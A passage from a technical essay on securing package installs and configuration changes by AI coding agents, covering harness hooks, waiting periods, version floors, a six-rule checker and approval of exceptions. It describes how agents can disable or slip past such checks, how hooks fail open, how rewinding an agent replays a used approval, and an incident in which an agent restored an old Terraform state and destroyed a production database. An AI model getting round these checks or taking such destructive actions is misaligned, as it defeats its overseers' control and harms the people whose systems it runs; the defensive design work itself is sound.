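- **Always invoked.** It must check every access, including those made by the operating system on a user's behalf. Many systems exempted the operating system, and attackers took advantage of that.
- **Tamper-proof.** If someone can alter the monitor, nobody can rely on its answers.
- **Small enough to verify.** Operating systems already had more than 100,000 instructions, too many to check thoroughly. Anderson wanted the security decisions in a small part that people could analyse and test.

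*ConfGuard* (2026) describes a fixed policy outside the model as the dominant defence for agents. One of its examples, Progent, lets an agent's permissions shrink but never silently grow, much as rollback protection only lets a version number rise.

*Agenra* (2026) focuses on the third condition. It checks an agent's tool calls with a small core whose functions have computer-checked mathematical proofs. The proofs assume that nobody can modify the monitor or the path from it to the tools. The monitor also cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote.

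A monitor can also enforce its rules correctly and still allow harm. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* reports a monitor that rejected all 750 invalid records in its tests and prevented every deletion outside the permitted set of files. But in 31 of 42 trials that tested misuse of legitimate access, the agent deleted files that it was allowed to delete. Similarly, a rule that requires libfoo 1.5 or later will accept a malicious libfoo 1.6.

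The monitor's information can be wrong too. YUL queries the registry for the latest release. If an attacker froze the registry's responses when libfoo 1.4 was the latest release, YUL would approve 1.4. A hook like this therefore still needs the expiring, signed metadata described earlier.

### Six places for a check

A team can use Anderson's conditions to compare the places where it could enforce a minimum version. Suppose an agent installs app 2.0, and an old lockfile makes the package manager choose libfoo 1.4. Neither the manifest nor the install command mentions libfoo.

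A hook that runs when the agent writes the manifest, such as YUL, acts before any download, so mistakes are easy to correct. It checks only what the agent declares, which in this example includes app but not libfoo.

A hook on the install command can stop a malicious package before any of its code runs. Bagmar and Saraf's hook covers packages named in a `pip install` command or in the requirements file it uses, but some install commands don't name any packages. They say a production version should check the final set of packages the package manager selects, which would include libfoo 1.4. Commercial tools such as Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain wrap the package manager and block packages listed in a malware database. Sharma and colleagues note that these tools accept an old release if the database doesn't flag it.

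**Package manager settings.** The package manager is a natural place for the check because it works out the final set of packages. But in 2026, of pip, Cargo and npm, only npm warned about known flaws, and its warning came too late to prevent the install. Bagmar and Saraf also found no package manager or agent that ranked registries by how far to trust them. An agent that can edit settings or add options to a command may be able to turn off an existing check.

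**Registry proxy.** A company can route every download through its own server, such as a private mirror that leaves out libfoo 1.4. The server receives requests for indirect dependencies too and works the same way for every harness. It can't check packages already on the machine, and it protects the machine only if the network blocks direct access to other registries.

**Build server.** The build server assembles the finished program from the project's files, so it can inspect every package in the result, no matter who added it or how. By then, any malicious install code has already run on the developer's machine. Update bots such as Dependabot and Renovate also act late. They detect an old version only after someone has sent it to the shared repository, and they only propose a change.

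**Deployment.** A final check can block the release of any program that contains libfoo 1.4. It covers everything that goes through the company's release process, but not software that runs only on a developer's machine.

| Place | Always invoked? | Tamper-proof? | Small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest write | No, it misses indirect dependencies | Only if administrators control the hook | The comparison is, but reading many file formats is harder |
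| Install command | No, installs take many forms | Only if administrators control the hook | The hook is, but the harness that runs it is not |
| Package manager settings | Only for that package manager | Not if the agent can change settings or options | No, the check is part of a large program |
| Registry proxy | For downloads, if the network allows no other route | Yes, if the agent has no account there | The rule is, but the server software is larger |
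| Build server | For everything built there | Yes, if the rules are outside the project | Yes, if it only compares a package list with minimum versions |
| Deployment | For everything released through it | Yes, if the agent can't change the release rules | Yes, for the same reason |

The later checks meet Anderson's conditions better, but the earlier ones prevent more damage, so the right place for a check depends on the threat. A build server can catch an accidental flaw like the one in libfoo 1.4 in time, but a team needs to stop a malicious package at the proxy or the install command, before its install code runs.

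Late checks have another advantage. *Kairos* argues that when violations are rare, letting an agent work and validating the result before it takes effect is more efficient than blocking each step. It also warns that a monitor that can only answer yes or no will either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through, because it can't fully know what the user intended. This is less of a problem for a version floor than for most rules, since a program can compare 1.4 with 1.5 without knowing the user's intent.

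An early hook and a late check also work well together. The hook corrects the agent while it is still working on the task, and the check catches what the hook missed.

### What harnesses offered by late 2026

None of the four harnesses that Bagmar and Saraf tested in June 2026 checked packages automatically. Claude Code and Codex instead let users add hooks, and Mistral AI's *Hooks* describes the same option for Mistral's coding agent. How reliably a hook enforces a version check depends on whether the harness always runs the hook, what happens when the hook fails, and who can turn it off.

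According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex's pre-command hook is "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary". The harness doesn't yet pass every kind of shell command to the hook, and an agent can often do the same work with another tool. The hook therefore fails Anderson's first condition for a reference monitor, although it can still correct unintentional mistakes.

Anthropic similarly warns that one of Claude Code's filters for choosing which commands trigger a hook is best-effort, and recommends the harness's permission system for firm prohibitions. Permission rules match tools, commands and file paths, so they can forbid an agent from running a particular installer, but they can't determine whether libfoo 1.4 has a flaw.

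A Claude Code hook can also crash, time out or fail to start because someone mistyped its location, and by default the command then usually goes ahead. An exit code of 1, the usual way for a program to report failure, doesn't block the command either; only code 2 does. A team that mistypes the location of its version check could therefore have no protection, and its only warning would be an error notice that nobody may read.

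From version 2.1.295, Claude Code has a setting that blocks the action when a hook fails. Sharma and colleagues tested YUL on version 2.1.287, where a registry lookup that took too long would probably have allowed the old release, although they describe YUL as a guarantee that no stale dependency gets through. With the setting on, agents can't install anything while the check is broken, but the team will notice the fault quickly.

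Both companies let administrators install hooks that ordinary users can't switch off. In Claude Code, an administrator can also block all other hooks and disable the mode that skips permission prompts. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes similar requirements for Codex that override users' settings. Codex also asks users to review each new or changed hook before it runs, which prevents a downloaded project from adding one unnoticed. The administrator's company has to deliver the hook's program to each machine itself, so it must store that program where the agent can't edit it.

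Teams can also use hooks to protect files. Anthropic publishes an example that blocks edits to `package-lock.json`, npm's lockfile, and tells the model why. That would discourage an agent from changing the lockfile to get past an error. But the example covers only the harness's file-editing tools, so changes made in other ways need a separate check.

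## Newest release or waiting period

Installing every new release immediately protects a machine against rollback but exposes it to malware in those releases. If someone hijacks the account of libfoo's developers and publishes a malicious libfoo 1.6, the registry signs it like any other upload. The usual defence is a waiting period, often called a cooldown, which sets a minimum age for any release that a machine or project installs. During that time, other people may discover the malware and get the release removed.

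A waiting period is a freeze that users impose on themselves. In the example repository, libfoo 1.5 came out at 11:00 on 10 March. With a three-day wait, a machine keeps the flawed 1.4 for another 72 hours. An attacker who controlled the mirror but held no keys could have kept the machine on 1.4 for only 22 hours. But a user who chooses to wait knows that 1.5 exists and can end the wait at any time.

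### How current tools apply a wait

The Python package managers pip and uv compare a release's upload time with a cutoff. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains how to set a three-day wait in uv's configuration file and announces a similar setting for pip 26.1. It recommends setting the wait for the whole machine so that every install is covered. If libfoo 1.6 is two days old, the package manager installs 1.5 instead. Anyone running the install command, including an agent, can bypass the wait by specifying zero days in the command.

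npm, pnpm, Yarn and Bun offer similar options, according to Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*. The update bot Renovate has had one since 2019, originally for a different reason. npm lets authors withdraw a release within 72 hours, which could break the builds of projects that had already adopted it.

Since 14 July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, has by default held back each update until the release has been on its registry for three days (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Projects can change the period or opt out. The default delays only the bot's own pull requests, so a developer or an agent can still install an hour-old release directly.

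Dependabot and Renovate both skip the wait for security updates by default. With pip and uv, users have to notice a security fix and bypass the wait themselves, so PyPI advises them to also run a vulnerability scanner.

Before the new default, few projects had chosen to wait. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular GitHub projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 had set a waiting period between July 2025 and April 2026. The most common general delay was seven days (64%). No project stopped waiting altogether, and those that changed their general delay all lengthened it. A few exempted packages that they wanted to update quickly, such as cryptographic libraries. These choices show that maintainers can tolerate a week's delay but, as Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge, not that a week is the right length.

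### Malicious releases caught within hours

Waiting works if someone else finds the malware first, and in several recent attacks on popular packages people found it quickly.

| Package, 2026 | First report after | Registry blocked or removed it after |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM (PyPI) | 1 hour 19 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx (PyPI) | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| axios 1.14.1 (npm) | About 40 minutes | 2 hours 54 minutes |

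Users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM releases more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. The whole package usually gets around 1,700 downloads a minute. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs fetch the newest release each time. A three-day waiting period would have protected all of these installs.

The axios times come from the maintainer's own report of the attack, which Solar Designer (2026) reposted in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*. axios is a JavaScript library for web requests with about 100 million downloads a week. The attackers posed as a company founder, invited the maintainer to a video meeting and persuaded him to install malware, which gave them access to his npm account. When users posted warnings, the attackers used that account to delete them. Codekeeper, citing the news site CyberScoop, reports around 600,000 downloads of the malicious versions.

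The malicious axios releases added a dependency called plain-crypto-js, whose first version was less than a day old. A package-age check like the one in Bagmar and Saraf's hook would have flagged it if the check covered indirect dependencies.

The Shai-Hulud worms, which spread by stealing publishing credentials, became common in 2026 (Trent, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, 2026). On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, which developers use to build websites. An outside researcher found the malicious versions after 20 minutes, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. One of the packages has more than 12 million downloads a week. In August, a variant called ChainDrop infected over 400 npm packages with two billion monthly installs (Muncaster, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly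 Installs*, 2026). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave a much higher count on the same day.

*The case for a cooldown* supports GitHub's default waiting period with a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which a wait could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. But people are most likely to notice an attack early when it is widely reported and targets a popular package. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, cite a 2020 study in which malicious packages took 209 days on average to be removed. GitHub also says that a wait does little against a dormant backdoor or a maintainer who turns to sabotage.

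### The case for updating faster

Attackers can also use a security fix to find the flaw it repairs, by comparing the old release with the new one. Locati (2026) argues that AI has made it very easy to turn a known flaw into an attack, and that deploying fixes sooner is the best thing most organisations could do for their security. That requires automated tests thorough enough for a team to trust a fix, automated deployment, and a complete record of each program's dependencies.

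David Wheeler of the Open Source Security Foundation was already calling for automated testing and rapid deployment in 2021. Sharma and colleagues cite his *Accelerate Deployment for the Vulnerability Tsunami* (August 2026) for the argument that the volume of new flaws requires faster updates. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, a guide from May of that year (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), attributes that volume to language models, which can now find flaws at a speed and scale that no human team can match.

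The available figures on attacks support the same conclusion. Qualys (2026), a security company, cites Mandiant's 2024 estimate that the time to exploitation is minus one day, meaning that attacks begin before the fix exists. Zero Day Clock's *Call to Action*, a campaign text, says that the median exploit now arrives within hours. According to Trinity Cyber, another security company, Verizon found that in 32% of the breaches it studied in 2026, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw.

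These figures are strong evidence for installing some fixes immediately, but weaker evidence for installing every new release immediately. Exploitation times leave out the many flaws that nobody ever exploits, and they cover all kinds of software.

Sharma and colleagues take the strictest position, with a hook, YUL, that requires the latest release. They object that waiting periods keep projects on old code longer, and cite an industry report in which the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version. A three-day wait adds little to that lag, most of which must come from teams that don't update at all. YUL would also have required agents to switch to the malicious LiteLLM release while it was online.

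The two rules can also leave an agent stuck. Once libfoo 1.6 appears, YUL rejects `libfoo==1.5` as stale, while a package manager with a three-day wait will not install 1.6. The agent can pass both checks by declaring `libfoo>=1.5`. YUL accepts the range, and the package manager then installs 1.5.

### A simple comparison

Suppose that *M* malicious releases a year would reach a group of projects that never wait, and that other people catch a share *c*(*d*) of them within *d* days. The projects also need *F* urgent fixes a year, and each day without a fix brings a chance *q* of a successful attack through that flaw. With a wait of *d* days for everything, the expected number of incidents a year is

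*M* × (1 − *c*(*d*)) + *F* × *q* × *d*.

The left-hand term falls quickly at first and then levels off, because people catch most malicious releases either early or only after a long time. The right-hand term rises with every day of delay.

This example uses invented numbers. Without a waiting period, 1,000 projects would install a total of 20 malicious releases a year. People catch 18 of these within a day and another within three days, but the last stays hidden for months. Each project needs ten urgent fixes a year, and *q* is 0.1%, so every day of delay adds 10 attacks. The last column assumes that 90% of urgent fixes skip the wait.

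| Wait | Malicious releases installed | Attacks through late fixes | Total | Total if 90% of fixes skip the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 day | 2 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 days | 1 | 30 | 31 | 4 |
| 7 days | 1 | 70 | 71 | 8 |

If fixes have to wait too, a one-day wait still helps in this example, but a three-day wait does more harm than good. It would break even only if *q* were about 0.06%. If most fixes skip the wait, even a seven-day wait is better than none, though a shorter one is better still.

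Real data would change the best length for the waiting period. If attackers exploit a flaw within hours of its fix being released, the first day of delay adds more risk than later days, which makes even a one-day wait for fixes hard to justify. The formula also weights every incident equally, although a worm that steals publishing credentials also harms other people.

How often a project updates matters at least as much. A team that installs from a lockfile and moves to the newest releases once a month has about a 1 in 240 chance of updating during the three hours that a malicious release is online. A waiting period adds little to that team's safety, but it helps far more with build servers and agents' containers that fetch the newest release on every run.

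### Pinning

A pin is in effect a waiting period with no end date, since the project stays on one version until somebody edits the manifest. To measure the drawbacks of pinning, He and colleagues worked out which dependencies npm would have installed for a large sample of npm packages and GitHub projects at five dates over a year, both with the original declarations and with every direct dependency pinned.

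| Average per project | As declared | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Known-vulnerable dependencies | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Links in the dependency tree that accept new releases automatically | 432 | 428 |

Pinning dependencies left projects with more old and vulnerable code. It hardly reduced the number of places where a malicious update could get in, because most of a project's dependencies are indirect and the developers of other packages decide which versions of those to accept.

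In projects with more than about 498 dependencies, pinning even increased the number of ways an attacker could get in. Suppose a project pins libfoo 1.5, but another of its packages needs 1.6 or later. npm installs both copies, and each may bring further dependencies that accept new releases automatically. Most other package managers can't install two versions side by side, so the same conflict is more likely to make the install fail.

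The study assumed that nobody updated a pin all year, so its results apply to neglected pins. A team that reviewed its pins every week would do better but would have more work. For finished applications, the study recommends a lockfile instead, because it also pins the versions of indirect dependencies. Only 44% of the GitHub projects in the study's data stored a lockfile with their code.

They also note that the whole debate rests on the assumption that malicious updates go unnoticed for a long time. The ones in LiteLLM, Telnyx and axios were noticed sooner. Against such attacks, waiting a few days gives nearly all the protection people hoped to get from pinning, and the project still receives updates.

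### If everyone waits

A waiting period protects users partly because other people install the release sooner and may discover malware in it. According to Integrity360, researchers at FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM malware because a bug in it started so many copies of one process that their machine crashed. If every user had waited three days, that crash would have come three days later, or the malware would have reached everyone at once when the wait ended.

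Security companies examine new releases as they appear, and PyPI works with outside researchers who scan uploads regularly, so detection does not depend entirely on victims. But scanners can miss even known malware. In September 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that npm's scanning had missed four new releases containing malware that researchers had already documented. Attackers could also respond to longer waits by programming their malware to stay inactive for a week.

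Waiting also helps others, because a worm can't steal credentials from a machine that hasn't installed it. If enough developers wait, each infected package leads to fewer new ones, and *M* falls for everybody. So a universal wait would probably lower both *M* and *c*(*d*), but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

The sensible response is to have some people install new releases immediately, on isolated machines with nothing worth stealing. He et al. simulated a related idea, in which the maintainers of 100 influential npm packages pin their dependencies, review every update and adopt the safe ones at once. This reduced the average spread of a malicious update by 30%, or by 76% when npm also let those packages pass their complete list of reviewed versions on to users. The simulation assumed that reviewers work instantly and never miss anything, so real gains would be smaller.

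### Letting an advisory shorten the wait

The evidence supports waiting by default and making an exception for urgent fixes, but the exception needs care because a hijacker can call any release an urgent fix. Suppose a machine runs libfoo 1.4 and waits three days before installing a new release. The developers publish a fix in 1.5, and two hours later a hijacker publishes a malicious 1.6, described in its release notes as a critical security update.

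1. The package manager finds that 1.5 and 1.6 are both too new, so by default it stays on 1.4.
2. It checks a signed list of security advisories from a source that libfoo's developers don't control. The list says that 1.4 has a flaw and that 1.5 fixes it.
3. It installs 1.5 early. Version 1.6 still has to wait, because no advisory names it.

If the advisory had cleared "1.5 or later", it would also have cleared the hijacker's release. The release notes must not count as evidence either, because whoever controls libfoo's account can write them, and an agent that reads them may believe them. The advisory therefore needs approval from someone outside the project, such as the staff of a vulnerability database.

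Dependabot and Renovate drop the wait entirely for security updates. Shortening it to a few hours instead would leave some time for scanning, in case the hijacker also gets a false advisory published. A six-hour wait would have outlasted the malicious releases of LiteLLM, Telnyx and axios. In the invented example, making the exempt fixes wait six hours would add about two attacks a year across the 1,000 projects. When attackers are already exploiting the flaw, even six hours is too long.

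Developers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and those fixes still have to wait. An attacker who can replay an old copy of the advisory list can also hide the advisory that would exempt a fix from the waiting period, so the list needs to expire quickly.

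## Rules for an agent that can install packages or change configuration

An agent that can install packages can often also disable the checks that protect those installs. It can add a registry, lower a version floor or turn off an expiry check, and give a plausible reason each time. A team can prevent this by writing a short list of conditions and having a program outside the model, here called the checker, test them on every install and configuration change.

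The six rules below combine older designs. The rules on signatures, metadata versions and expiry dates come from The Update Framework. The version floor follows Uptane and Android, and the rule against altering the check follows Anderson's condition that a monitor must be tamper-proof. The rule on sources is there because most agents accept unfamiliar registries.

| Rule | What it stops |
|---|---|
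| 1. Each package comes from the registry approved for that package | Installs from an attacker's registry |
| 2. The file's hash matches metadata that enough authorised keys have signed | Altered or forged packages |
| 3. The metadata version is not below the highest one seen | Rollback attacks |
| 4. The metadata has not expired | Freeze attacks |
| 5. The release is at or above its version floor | Flawed old releases that current metadata still lists |
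| 6. The agent does not change keys, thresholds, floors, sources, the clock or the check itself | Removal of the other five rules |

Rule 1 has to name a registry for each package, because a general list of acceptable registries would let any of them supply any package. In one test, Bagmar and Saraf built a project that needed a private package called httpclient from an extra registry. That registry also offered a fake release 99.0.0 of pytest, a popular testing tool. pip searches all the registries it is given and installs the highest version it finds, so agents that followed the instructions also installed the fake pytest. If the team had approved the extra registry for httpclient alone, pytest would still have come from PyPI.

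Rules 2 to 4 need signed metadata that PyPI doesn't yet appear to publish for its packages. A team that wants to follow all six rules therefore has to run a private mirror and sign its own package list. Rules 1, 5 and 6 work with any registry.

### The rules as one predicate

The predicate is a true-or-false test with two inputs. The first, *x*, is the agent's proposed result, meaning the files it would add and the settings the machine would then have. The second, *S*, is a state stored on a server outside the sandbox (the restricted environment where the agent's commands run), and the agent has no account on that server.

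```
allowed(x, S) is true if

  for every package file f that x adds or replaces,
  where f is release v of package p, from registry a, under metadata m:

    1.  a = S.source[p]
    2.  at least S.threshold[a] different keys in S.keys[a] signed m,
        and m lists hash(f) for release v of p
    3.  m.version >= S.seen[a]
    4.  m.expires > S.now
    5.  v >= S.floor[p],
        or S.exceptions allows (p, v, x.project) at S.now

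  and

    6.  every protected setting in x has the value that S gives it
```

For simplicity, *m* stands for the whole chain of signed files, from the timestamp to the release list. The protected settings are those named in rule 6. `S.floor` holds a separate minimum for each release series.

The predicate tests the result because an agent can reach it in many ways. It can put libfoo 1.4 on a machine by editing a manifest, running an installer, unpacking an archive or restoring a backup. A check limited to certain commands would miss some of these.

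Rules 1 to 5 apply only to files that the request adds or replaces. If they also covered everything already installed, raising libfoo's floor would block an urgent fix to app until someone upgraded libfoo. A separate scheduled job can check for installed packages below their floors.

After an allowed install, the checker raises `S.seen` to the new metadata version. It lowers `S.seen` only when new root metadata replaces stolen keys, as The Update Framework requires. People must sign any other change to *S*.

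The stored state also needs protection against rollback. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a "second-order rollback attack", in which an attacker supplies an old list of permitted versions with its genuine signature. The administrator then chooses a version from that list that the organisation has since banned. To prevent this, the server can number each version of *S* and keep the latest number in a hardware counter.

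The checker may also lose contact with the server. *Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and colleagues based on experience at Google, warns against letting everything through in that case, because an attacker could then disable the check by flooding the network. It suggests that each machine keep a copy of the last good list. A checker could use such a copy for a limited time and then refuse new installs.

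### Defaults that an agent may override

The predicate omits "prefer the newest release" because there are often good reasons to break that rule, so it works better as a default. A waiting period is also a default, since urgent fixes have to skip it. Declaring a version range instead of pinning an exact version is a default too.

The checker can log each departure from a default and the agent's stated reason. Choosing libfoo 1.5 over 1.6 for a bad reason does little harm if both are above the floor, but letting the agent override the floor in the same way could do a lot of harm.

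A malicious libfoo 1.6 published through a hijacked account would still satisfy all six rules. Only the waiting period protects against this attack, so agents should not be allowed to shorten the default period without an advisory.

### Five requests on the libfoo repository

Suppose it is 15:00 on 10 March, four hours after the developers published libfoo 1.5. The team has set a floor of 1.5, and one of its machines has already received snapshot 41, so `S.seen` is 41. An agent makes the first four requests that afternoon and the fifth two days later.

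| Request | Rules that fail | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Update libfoo from 1.4 to 1.5 | None | Allow |
| Pin `libfoo==1.4`, because a test fails under 1.5 | 5 | Refuse and suggest 1.5 |
| Add a registry address from the project's README | 6 | Refuse and ask a person |
| Install app in a fresh container, through a mirror that sends snapshot 40 | 3 and 5 | Refuse and try another mirror |
| Lower libfoo's floor to 1.4, because 1.5 crashes in production | 6 | Refuse and ask the approvers |

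The first request passes every rule. The package comes from the approved registry, the signatures and hash are correct, the snapshot number matches the stored number, 41, and its timestamp is valid until the next day. If the team has a waiting period, release 1.5 can skip it because of the advisory for libfoo 1.4.

The pin to 1.4 passes the first four rules because the registry still lists that release and its hash is correct. It fails only the minimum-version rule. If the test failure is real, the agent can repair the code or ask for an exception.

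The checker can't tell whether the registry at the new address belongs to the company or to an attacker, but a person who knows the company's systems probably can. The approval request should name the address and the package the project needs from it, so that the person can approve the registry for that package alone.

Snapshot 40 passes the expiry rule because its timestamp does not expire until 09:00 the next morning. The fresh container has no record of earlier metadata, but snapshot 40 still fails the version rule because another machine's install recorded the number 41 on the server. The floor would also have blocked libfoo 1.4, but it protects only packages for which someone has set a floor. If none of the team's machines had received snapshot 41 yet, snapshot 40 would have passed the version rule too.

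The request to lower the floor may be justified, but it fails because the agent has no authority to make the change. A person now has to decide what to do about production.

### Justified rollbacks

The first step in ending an outage is usually to return to the last version that worked. Joyner and colleagues note that many production problems are self-inflicted, caused by bugs in intended changes. They reject allowing every rollback, because attackers could bring back old flaws for which reliable exploits already exist. They also reject banning rollbacks, because a faulty update would then leave the service broken until the team had built a new release.

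Waiting to raise the minimum allowed version avoids some conflicts between blocking rollbacks and recovering from a bad update. In one scheme, the release that fixes a flaw doesn't raise the minimum, because security fixes can have bugs too. The next release raises it, once the fix has run well in production. MITRE's *Firmware Rollback Protections*, guidance for embedded devices, also blocks older firmware only after the new firmware has been shown to work. It describes raising the minimum either automatically or on command.

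For libfoo, this would mean leaving the minimum version at 1.4 for a few days after 1.5 came out, during which an agent could install the flawed release. The delay is reasonable for a minor flaw but hard to defend for one that attackers are already using. Joyner and colleagues suggest a command that raises the minimum early when a flaw is being exploited.

If the floor is already at 1.5 when production breaks, the team has two ways back.

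The first is to republish the old code under a higher number. Libfoo's developers take the code of 1.4, add only the security fix, and release it as 1.5.1. The new release passes all six rules, and the registry's metadata version rises as it would for any other release. The developers must include the fix, because a floor based on release numbers would accept 1.5.1 even without it. Republishing takes time and requires a working build system during an outage. A team that doesn't develop libfoo would have to build its own patched copy and approve its private mirror as the source.

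The second way is a signed exception, which is faster but leaves the flaw in place. It should state exactly what it permits:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Package and release | libfoo 1.4, with its hash |
| Project | app, in production |
| Valid | 18:00 on 12 March to 18:00 on 14 March |
| Reason | libfoo 1.5 crashes under heavy load |
| Temporary protection | The firewall blocks requests that reach the flaw |
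| Signatures | Two people on the on-call list |

Lowering the floor to 1.4 would also end the outage, but it would let every project install the flawed release, and somebody would have to remember to raise the floor again. The exception expires automatically, but expiry blocks only new installs, so the server should also alert the team while libfoo 1.4 is still running.

An exception to the version floor has to specify which release it allows. Joyner and colleagues describe an attack called unzipping, which works when each release always accepts at least one older release. The attacker goes back one release at a time until they reach one they can exploit. An exception for "one release below the floor" would create the same problem if someone could use it repeatedly.

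Whenever the approvers raise the version floor, they can also sign an exception that lets an agent reinstall the exact build that was running in production, provided it does so within the next 48 hours. If the new release crashes at night, the agent can then restore the old build without waking anyone.

Controlled rollback can be fast. Burke and colleagues built Rebound, a monitor outside the application that checks each rollback against a policy, restores the program, its configuration and its data together, and keeps a log that can't be altered without detection. It can permanently block rollback to a given version. In tests with GitLab, a service for building and releasing software, Rebound added less than a second to simple builds and under 5% to the time for complex ones. Applications need small changes to use it, and the tests did not involve AI agents.

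### Compatibility pins and urgent repairs

Fixed rules can't account for circumstances, as the Java 7 project in the study of YUL shows. Both agents usually pinned Kotlin 1.5.32 or 1.6.21 for it. Sharma and colleagues report that DeepSeek found a suitable release by building the project with older and older versions until one worked. YUL rejects the result as stale even though the engineering was careful.

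This is an argument against always requiring the newest version, and a much weaker one against floors. Under the six rules, either Kotlin pin passes unless someone has set a floor above it. If every release that supports Java 7 turned out to have a serious flaw, the project would need an exception and would have to renew it whenever it expired. Renewal is a nuisance, but it also reminds the team that it depends on software that no longer gets fixes.

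Urgent repairs are a harder case. Suppose attackers are exploiting app and the developers have published a fix, but the job that signs the mirror's timestamps failed last night. Rule 4 then prevents the agent from installing the fix.

Joyner and colleagues generally advise against security checks that depend on the date, because people trying to restore a service will be tempted to turn off the whole check. They prefer version numbers and lists of what is valid, but these can't replace expiry here because they don't reveal a freeze. They also suggest measuring elapsed time without relying on the time of day. A permanently running server could do this by counting the hours since it last received new metadata, which would at least remove the need for an accurate clock.

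The best answer to the failed signing job is to make re-signing quick. People with the right keys sign a new timestamp by hand, and the fix then passes every rule. If they can't, they can sign an exception to rule 4 for that one file and its hash. Joyner and colleagues recommend that emergency releases go through the normal release system with its speed limits raised, because emergency procedures that nobody has practised tend to fail. Exceptions can fail for the same reason, so a team should use the exception process for small cases before relying on it for a large one.

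The rules will still sometimes delay a repair that an agent had correctly worked out. The harm depends mostly on how long it takes to reach an approver, which might be ten minutes with someone on call. A small project whose only maintainer is asleep could wait all night, so it might sensibly set fewer floors.

### Who may approve an exception

The approver should be a person who did not make the request and who signs with a key the agent can't use. Typing "yes" in the agent's chat window is weaker, because the agent's harness handles the reply.

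Two approvers are better than one for anything that affects production. Google's analysis of its outages from 2015 to 2018, summarised by Joyner and colleagues, found that a meaningful fraction began with one person's action that no procedure or program had checked. Requiring approval from any two of five people on call adds a second check without making the team depend on any one of them.

The checker should write the summary that approvers read, because a misled agent will pass on the false information that misled it. The checker should take the package, release, hash, known flaws and expiry time from its own records, and show the agent's reason separately. Burke and colleagues apply the same principle to audits, where the monitor has to produce the log because the application might be faulty or malicious.

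A used approval must also stay used after a rollback. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this using Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B. An agent received a single-use approval and carried out the approved action. The researchers then rewound the agent to just after it received the approval, so it held the approval again and had no memory of using it. When the server checked only the signature, the approval worked a second time in both attempts. When the server kept a record of used approvals, it rejected every reuse. The test was very small, but the mechanism is simple enough that the sample size hardly matters. A bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, describes the same failure, in which single-use tokens returned after an administrator restored a snapshot.

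Requiring approval from several signers helps only if they make different mistakes. Copies of one AI model are available to approve requests at any hour, but they share their training and so may make the same mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly approves 5% of bad requests. Two independent reviewers with that error rate would both approve only 0.25% of them. If four in five of the mistakes come from something two copies share, both copies would approve about 4%, which is only slightly better than using one copy.

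Models from different companies may not be independent either. Every agent that Bagmar and Saraf tested installed the known-vulnerable pins, so no signature threshold among those agents would have blocked them. This evidence is indirect, because the agents were setting up projects rather than reviewing each other's requests, and an instruction to check versions might have changed the outcome. A poisoned README could also mislead every reviewer that reads it.

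A model can still be a useful reviewer if it can only object. Its approval should never count towards the threshold. If its objection sends a request to a person, the check takes some time when the objection is mistaken but may prevent a break-in when it is correct.

### Old settings that come back

Configuration can revert to an old version just as packages can, and it usually has less protection. An old configuration file may restore a key the team has since revoked, reopen a network port it has closed, or turn off a check. The file is authentic and was correct when it was saved.

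Cloud services make such restorations easy. Amazon's cloud keeps up to five versions of each access policy a customer writes to control who may do what, and AWS's *Versioning IAM policies* (2025) explains that the customer can return to any of them at any time. A detection rule from the security monitoring company Splunk, *AWS SetDefaultPolicyVersion*, raises an alert when someone does so, because an earlier version may grant wider permissions than the current one. An attacker who can switch between saved versions but not write new ones may still gain permissions this way.

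The best-documented case with an agent was an accident. In early 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). The work involved Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a state file listing the ones it manages. Grigorev says he didn't notice the agent unpack an archive and replace the current state file with an older one (alexeyondata, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*). The agent then ran `terraform destroy`. He let it continue because he thought it would delete only some newly created resources.

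The command deleted the live database, the network and the servers behind his company's course platform. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* adds that the automated backups were also deleted, which put two and a half years of data at risk, and that AWS later restored a snapshot. Every command was valid, and the agent had permission to run it. The older file evidently listed the production system among the things to delete.

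Rule 6 can cover configuration if the team adds its security settings to the protected list. For example, an agent might restore last month's configuration file to fix downloads that have started to time out on a build server.

| Setting in the old file | Current state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Download timeout of 60 seconds | 10 seconds | Allow |
| Key C is trusted | Revoked after a theft | Refuse |
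| Remote login open to the internet | Closed | Refuse |
| Metadata expiry check off | On | Refuse |

The checker rejects the whole file and lists the three settings that differ from *S*. The agent can then write a new file with the old timeout and the current security settings. This is like republishing old code under a higher version number, because it restores the useful part without the revoked key.

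Testing the contents of Grigorev's state file wouldn't have helped, because it had no forbidden setting in it and the only problem was that the file was old. Files like this need a version counter stored outside the agent's reach, so that the checker can block an older copy from replacing a newer one. They also show the main weakness of rule 6, which protects only what somebody thought to list.

### Rewinding an agent's work

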